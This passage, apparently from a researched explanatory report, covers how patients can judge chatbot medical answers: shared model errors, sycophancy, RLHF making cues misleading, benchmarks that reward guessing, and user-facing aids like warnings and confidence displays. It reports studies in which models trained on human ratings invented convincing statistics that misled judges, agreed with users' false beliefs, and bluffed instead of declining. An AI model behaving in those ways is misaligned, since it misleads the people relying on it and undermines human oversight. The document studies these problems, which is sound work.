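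More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they came from different developers. Models with different names can also be nearly identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A user who consulted both would have gained almost no independent check.

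A second measure is the correlation between two systems' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. In the shared-error example it is 0.44. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for three much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly chose the better of two answers in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.56, the error rate of agreed answers in the four-option example would rise from 3.4% to about 4%.

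Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote among them was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more than the 92% average for a single model. Small open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones but were also much less accurate, and a panel that mixed both kinds was right 91.5% of the time. So a less accurate second adviser isn't better just because it makes different mistakes. The models were judging pairs of answers rather than answering patients, so the correlation for medical advice could be higher or lower.

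The most favourable evidence for agreement comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from different developers solve problems separately and used their majority answer to choose among 12 solutions by one model, Qwen3-235B. On one set of competition problems, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a vote among Qwen's own solutions. On graduate-level science, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been chance. The models never all gave the same wrong answer on those competition problems, but they did on 3% of the science questions, 4% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 14% of a broad test with ten answer options.

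The problems on which the panel never shared a wrong answer have whole-number answers between 0 and 999, so two models that make different mistakes will rarely give the same number. Medical questions have far fewer plausible answers, and misconceptions common in writing about health can lead several models to the same wrong answer.

A second system will often catch what the first one missed. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a test of 12 leading models on 211 mistakes that medical experts had confirmed. Most were mistakes that some models made and others avoided.

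### Asking the same system again

Many users will repeat the question to the chatbot they already have open. This is a much weaker check, because the same gap in a model's training can produce the same error each time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each question in a medical exam eight times. All eight answers matched on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

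Larger models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put each graduate science question to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave matching answers less often but was slightly more accurate. Stronger current models make fewer errors on such questions, so these error rates are out of date, but repeating a question still can't reveal an error that a model makes every time.

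Challenging an answer is more informative than repeating the question. Wang and colleagues had their system search for evidence against its unanimous answers and then answer again with that evidence. It changed between 14% and 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer was therefore a fairly good warning that the original was wrong, but the system kept most of its wrong answers. A user who just types "are you sure?" gives the model no new evidence, so the results may differ from those in the study.

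### How people respond to several systems

People can give too much weight to agreement between AI systems. In the experiments in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants making decisions with several AI advisers felt strong pressure to conform when the advisers were unanimous, and relied on them too much. A dissenting opinion reduced this pressure. Goldman's warning about experts who merely repeat one another also applies to AI panels.

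The user can create shared errors too. The benchmarks gave every model the same complete question, but a patient may forget to tell either system about a blood thinner. Both systems may then recommend a painkiller that is dangerous for this patient, even if their training has nothing in common. Their agreement would show only that both gave a reasonable answer to an incomplete question. One way to find such gaps is to ask each system which missing facts could change its advice, and their answers may differ.

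A second system may also be less independent if it has seen the first one's reply. The models in Liu's panel solved each problem without seeing one another's work, but a user may paste in the first answer and ask whether it is right. The ChatGPT Health test showed that including relatives' reassuring opinions in the prompt can shift the advice, although it did not test pasting in another chatbot's reply. It is safer to describe the symptoms to the second system from scratch and then compare the answers.

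The man with the numb fingers has two replies that disagree. In the example with shared errors, each would have a 42% chance of being right. His actual chance of a stroke depends on how common strokes are among people with his symptoms, but even a chance far below 42% would be reason enough to go to the emergency department without asking a third chatbot.

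## How training on human ratings changes what the cues mean

A cue that helps people recognize accurate answers from one version of a model may not help with the next, because developers train models partly on what people like. If raters reward a feature that used to go with accurate answers, training can lead the model to add it to inaccurate ones too. Someone who learned to trust the feature in the older model will then be too ready to believe the newer model's mistakes.

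### From votes to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people voting for the answer they prefer in each pair. Developers use these votes to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score r. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, as leaderboards do, but to score individual answers rather than AI models.

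Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No person has to read the answers at this stage.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what the last step does in the ideal case:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores. Correctness enters the formula only through r, so it counts only as far as the raters noticed and rewarded it. If they could not tell right answers from wrong ones, training will make the features they liked more common without improving accuracy.

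### How a rewarded cue loses validity

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 800 right. It gives an exact figure, such as a percentage, in 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, because it is more likely to have a figure when it knows the subject. Raters like exact figures but can't check the answers. Training on their ratings then multiplies the odds of a figure by 16 in every answer and changes nothing else. The share of right answers with a figure rises from 60% to 96% (odds of 1.5 to 24), and the share of wrong answers with one rises from 20% to 80% (odds of 0.25 to 4).

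| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a figure | 480 of 800 | 768 of 800 |
| Wrong answers with a figure | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Share right, with a figure | 92% | 83% |
| Share right, without a figure | 67% | 44% |
| AUC of the cue | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The model is as accurate as before, but a user who accepts every answer with a figure now accepts 160 wrong answers instead of 40. A missing figure is now a stronger sign that an answer is wrong, though only 72 answers lack one. The raters had a good reason to prefer figures when they voted, but the training weakened that reason.

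### Reward models that exaggerate people's tastes

AI answers can also show more of a feature because the reward model learns the raters' preferences inaccurately. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same collection of votes. They had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature.

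The reward models disagreed with the majority of these people on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. On average, as a feature became stronger, human preference fell slightly (a correlation of −0.12) but the reward models' scores rose (0.36).

In a sample of the training votes, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Those answers may have been better for other reasons, and the reward models may have learned to favor the jargon instead. A patient who takes technical language as a sign of expertise could make the same mistake. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on examples in which the exaggerated version lost, the models' disagreement with people fell only to 32.5%.

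### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings makes wrong answers harder to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct. Ten students had ten minutes each to judge the programs and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

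| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, votes from Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. With the first reward, the judges did worse than if they had guessed at random. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its errors misled people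 far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code and report that the reward models for the passage task never saw the passage. The language model saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score only how good an argument sounded.

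Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, giving both models the full passage and switching to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, but their result is good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as the original figures suggest. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately in its design.

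The flawed set-up does resemble what happens when a lay person votes on two medical answers. The voter also lacks the information needed to tell which is right, and can reward only how convincing each answer is. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters.

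### Warm answers

Arena's voters tended to prefer cheerful answers, which gives developers a reason to train for a friendly tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how such training affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies. The training involved no votes, so the results show the effect of training for warmth, not of training on ratings in general.

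Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's summary gives 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same name (2026) gives a medical example: most models answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

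The difference between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." People asking about a frightening symptom may well do both.

To check whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, and error rates fell by 0.32 points for each additional 100 characters, but controlling for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer comparing those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

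A friendly tone is still a poor reason to reject an answer. If warmth raised a system's error rate from 20% to 27.4%, and a user saw equal numbers of warm and ordinary answers, tone would distinguish right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUC 0.55). Developers may also be able to train a system to be both warm and accurate, for example on replies from therapists who disagree kindly.

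### Agreement with a user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

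Choosing among drafts by reward score can turn a slight tendency to agree with users into a strong one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its drafts, and the reward model scores every such draft above every correction. If the system writes eight drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, it will endorse the belief 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If only 1% of drafts endorsed the belief, the figure would be 8%. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for RLHF. Agreement grows most when the original model's answers are split between agreeing and correcting, and hardly at all when it reliably corrects the error. Sycophancy is therefore a greater danger on questions the model doesn't answer reliably.

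One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. The analysis behind it concerns prompts that contain a false belief, so a developer would have to identify those prompts. Penalising all agreement would also make a model less likely to confirm what a patient has got right.

A sycophantic model's agreement is weak evidence, like the agreement of Goldman's second adviser, who repeats the first. Suppose the man with the numb fingers tells a model he thinks he has a pressed nerve, and this guess has a 50% chance of being right. If the model endorses 95% of true guesses and 5% of false ones, its agreement should raise his confidence to 95%. If it instead endorses 40% of false guesses, his confidence should rise only to about 70%. He would learn more by describing his symptoms and leaving out his guess.

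### Citations that judges reward

Voters in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones, but researchers seem to be more discriminating. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers between cited answers to scientific questions. It also examined 169 choices by a separate group with doctoral-level training. Both groups could look at the sources.

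In the larger set, an answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its citations were more varied than its rival's by one standard deviation, and fell by 3.5 points when it had more citations in total. Length had no clear effect. In the smaller set, more varied citations raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points, while extra citations lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the list at the end lowered it by 10.1 points. Longer answers gained 21.4 points in this set, so expertise did not make people indifferent to length.

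Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open-weight models. In the larger set, all four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. None clearly penalised mismatched citations, as the researchers had. The models were given only the answers, so they could not check whether a source supported a claim.

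Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the automated judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose an answer. Attaching the links to the wrong titles lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was statistically clear for just two of the judges. A developer who relied on such judges would thus do little to train a model to link to the right page, which a reader needs to check a claim. However, the main analysis is correlational, and neither it nor the experiment measured whether the sources supported the answers.

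### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also use test scores to choose between models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests encourage models to bluff. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

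A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes the incentive. If p is the chance of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than L / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

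The conflict appeared when four leading models from 2025 were tested on 4,326 difficult factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and gave no final answer if they did not. The published scores imply the following results.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
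| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 72%, 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 53%, 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 51%, 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 55%, 63% |

The check would usually help patients who act on the answers, because it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. But all four models would have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard.

Some guessing starts before models are trained on human ratings. Learning to predict text teaches a model what a plausible answer looks like, even when it has too little information to know the true one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. A rare side effect mentioned in a single report might be similar. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that such errors are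 not inevitable in a finished system, because it can decline to answer.

The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and a developer can penalise errors in its own training regardless of what public tests reward.

### Rewards that depend on accuracy

The most direct way to keep cues reliable is to reward correct answers. A developer can do this automatically for exam questions with an answer key, and both Wen's and Chandna's results suggest that it works much better than rewarding what sounds right to a judge who lacks the facts. But few patients ask questions like these. Whether the man should go to hospital this morning depends on facts missing from his message, and a good reply might ask for them.

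Criteria written by physicians, like HealthBench's, can cover such cases. If used as a reward, they could favour a plain answer that mentions the emergency department over a polished one that doesn't. But a model could also learn to address every likely criterion, which would make answers longer without making the urgent advice easier to find.

Penalizing confident errors could make a hedge or a refusal a better sign of doubt, provided the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A penalty that is too high would lead the model to withhold correct answers, and users would lose good advice.

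### Are newer models better calibrated?

The original GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's 2023 results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. Some later models have become better at declining to answer. On one set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, released later in 2025, answered slightly fewer correctly but made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

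The four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test could adjust to some extent. When told that a wrong answer would lose one point, GPT-5 raised its score under that rule from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4 raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the extra check. They would have scored higher by refusing every question, so they were still badly overconfident.

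Figures for models from 2026 suggest that developers differ widely. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the AA-Omniscience test. It also lists GPT-5.5 as getting 57% of the questions right, so the 86% must be the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The website doesn't account for this, so it greatly overstates the number of errors per right answer.

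On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly, and 61% of the answers it gave were right. A model with the same knowledge but a hallucination rate of 36% would be right in 79% of its answers. Two systems can therefore know the same amount, while a direct answer from one deserves considerably more trust. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show which system to choose today.

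## Warnings, confidence displays and other aids to judgement

Alongside an answer, an AI tool can show users a warning that AI makes mistakes, a percentage for the model's confidence, colour on doubtful words, or a list of sources. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly hoping to stop people from accepting wrong answers. But an aid can do that by making people accept fewer answers of every kind, including right ones.

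Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the system is. Suppose an aid lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept by w, and the share of right answers they accept by r. Let D be how many times as much damage they suffer from accepting a wrong answer as from rejecting a right one. The aid does more good than harm if

w × (share of answers that are wrong) × D > r × (share of answers that are right)

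If a system is right 95% of the time, a warning that cut acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points would lead people to accept 5 fewer wrong answers and 95 fewer right ones in every 1,000. The warning would be worth having only if accepting a wrong answer were more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (D above 19). An aid that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones makes them accept fewer wrong answers, with little or no drop in the right answers they accept.

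### Disclaimers

The most familiar aid is a fixed warning such as "AI can make mistakes". It appears under every answer, so it can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Models also add disclaimers to some answers, for instance that they are not doctors, but there is little sign that these mark the less reliable answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relationship with the share that could have harmed the patient.

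The absence of a disclaimer doesn't show that an answer is reliable. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, models added a disclaimer to 82.8% of their answers to text questions but only 28% of their answers to questions with images. Three leading models included one in at least 84% of their text answers but in none of their image answers. If a patient uploads a scan and sees no disclaimer, that is no reason to think the model is better at reading scans.

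Evidence on how people respond is mixed, as it was in Denecke and Gabarron's study. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites research in which disclaimers alone barely affected behaviour, and other research in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. That contact may catch the mistake if the person was given a wrong answer, but it adds a visit if the answer was right.

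### Fuller warnings about risk

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only the standing one-line warning. The other 384 first read a set of cards. Each card named a risk, showed a health conversation that had gone wrong, and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some sets covered risks specific to health, and others covered risks of AI in general. Some also explained how language models work, for example that they generate text by probability. All participants then read the same five conversations, with answers by GPT-5.2, on topics such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

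The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, nearly half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while explaining how models worked had no clear effect. But people who read the cards were no more confident about when to use AI for health questions (3.85, against 3.97 for the standing line, a difference that could be due to chance). Many commented that they should be cautious and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

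The effects also depended on how much people already knew about language models, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two questions. Among participants who saw only the standing line, those who knew least trusted AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it. The cards brought the least-informed participants' trust closer to that of the better-informed, but only the better-informed became more confident about when to rely on AI. People who prefer not to think analytically became less confident. The researchers ran at least ten exploratory tests of this kind, and only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that number of tests.

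Reading the cards made people more likely to prefer a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. People preferred AI for companionship whether or not they had read the cards.

Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject an answer, so it doesn't show whether the cards prevented or caused errors. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system too much, and the researchers did not measure how much trust it deserved. The cards showed only failures, adapted from published lists of risks. One participant objected, "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". If that was true, the cards may have made this person too sceptical of a better system. Every participant saw either the standing line or the cards, so the results also can't show whether the standing line has any effect.

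### Doubt about words, arguments or whole answers

Unlike a standing warning, a display of the model's confidence can vary between answers, so it might help in the way that matched wording did in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays. The 192 US participants had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could open the links in its answers or search Google in the same window.

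One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shading for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
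|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.66 |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 0.61 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 0.65 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 0.66 |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The lower figure for the single percentage could be due to chance. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no display), and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers.

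Villavicencio and colleagues treat this as a warning that more detail doesn't make people more careful, but extra agreement is harmful only when a system is often wrong. If the shading had the same effect with a system that was right 95% of the time, people would accept 56 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones in every 1,000. They would be better off unless accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

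Perhaps the shading increased agreement because the unshaded words looked reliable. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "often" and "commonly", a choice that makes no difference to the patient, and then assign a high probability to the wrong dose.

The diagram mainly led people to check other sources less often. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. One said the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". But their searches were better targeted, since they searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right. Their final accuracy was about the same as that of people with no display (65% and 66%), so checking less did little harm to their accuracy here.

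These results reflect the quality of the model's uncertainty estimates as well as how they were displayed. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and the researchers did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates. Each display also required a different method of estimating uncertainty, so the displays differed in more than their level of detail.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared shaded words with two other aids, using about 400 people. They answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it, another's had its improbable words shaded, and a third's gave the reasoning but left out the conclusion. A control group saw plain advice. The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and calculated

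appropriate reliance ratio = (share of right advice followed) / (share of wrong advice followed)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each aid reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but in general none made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some groups, people became more confident after a poor decision.

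The ratio can also rise while people miss out on many right answers. If people went from following 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice to following 30% and 10%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3. But with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would follow 10 fewer wrong answers and 285 fewer right ones in every 1,000.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied simpler displays with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. For labetalol, the wrong answer was a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a label or speech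 bubble with "high" or "low" confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or icons with a sentence about how far sources agreed.

Readers rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63, an AUC of about 0.55. Signs of high confidence raised the rating by about as much as being right did (3.77, against 3.62 for low confidence). The researchers had added the confidence signs to right and wrong answers alike, so the signs could not help readers tell which answers were right.

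Showing "high" confidence on every right answer and "low" on every wrong one would have worked only slightly better. The effects of correctness and displayed confidence added together, which suggests that such a display would have widened the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points. By comparison, ratings of the same kind of answer typically varied by about 0.9 points between people. Readers also rated medical answers slightly lower than the others whatever the display, and the drop was as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

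The kind of display made little difference, and no detectable difference once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust then fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. It fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Patients who never learn the right answer can't adjust their trust in this way.

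People disagree about what an AI's stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. A display could avoid this confusion by stating how many out of 100 answers with the same confidence rating were right, but the developer would first have to measure that on questions like the user's.

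### Finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

A single confidence percentage for a page of text gives a reader little idea which parts to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks words, sentences and passages, as well as places where two statements seem to conflict. It ranks the marks by how much they need checking, describes what might be wrong with each and suggests how to find out.

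Researchers tested U-Lens on 18 regular AI users aged 18 to 26. Each participant reviewed two long answers by the small model Qwen3-8B about a person, a historical event or a scientific topic. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw a label on each sentence rating its support as low, medium or high. Participants had five checks per answer and could use each to open a Wikipedia page or ask a model, among other options.

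U-Lens clearly helped participants find statements worth checking. With it, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, against 62.5% with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance.

Readers may overlook errors in unmarked text. One participant said of a possible error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 worried that following the marks interrupted their reading and made the whole answer harder to understand. Mei and colleagues also avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. In a more accurate answer, more of the marks would fall on true statements, so readers would more often check or delete correct details.

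### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives some of the clearest evidence on both kinds of error. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional system whose answers the researchers produced with GPT-4o. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw all four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

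| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |

The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial, so participants found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Explanations made them accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Among the aids with figures for both errors, only links clearly reduced overreliance (accepting wrong answers) without causing underreliance (rejecting right ones).

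Chatbots nearly always give explanations, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links had a smaller benefit in that comparison, with people accepting about 2 points more right answers and 6 points fewer wrong ones. The links were also unusually good, because they all led to real pages on the subject. Those pages tended to be accurate even when Theta was wrong, so a reader who opened one could often find the mistake. In practice, many citations don't support the claim they follow, and a reader would learn less from those.

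Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI gave a wrong answer with links, even people who opened one gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Part of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment readers could have rejected every self-contradicting answer without losing a right one. However, only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves,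 and the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Readers also needed no special knowledge to notice these contradictions, whereas a patient might not recognize that two statements about a drug are incompatible.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A reader who opens a link still has to find the relevant passage. An interface can show that passage next to the claim, as the exact quotations in the study by Zhang and colleagues would allow. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence from a set of scientific papers. The system also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

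They tested it on 26 NASA researchers, who are experts in other fields rather than lay users. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words, written by a language model, about four papers on missions to Mars. For one draft they used PaperTrail. For the other they used an ordinary interface that showed the source passage behind a highlighted sentence. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

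reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

| Average | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that participants had too little time and attention left to act on their doubts. Participants had a guideline of 20 minutes per draft, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest change in reliance.

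The count of edited words doesn't show whether people corrected mistakes or made accurate sentences worse. A person who found the draft sound and left it alone would have a high reliance score, but that reliance would be justified. PaperTrail may have taught people something true about the model's weaknesses, but as with the risk cards, lower trust has not yet been shown to lead to better decisions.

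### Habits for a lay reader

Opening the source behind a claim before acting on it remains the best-supported habit. A smaller study that preceded the experiment with Theta also supports it. In that study, 16 people each asked ChatGPT three questions. They answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. In 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

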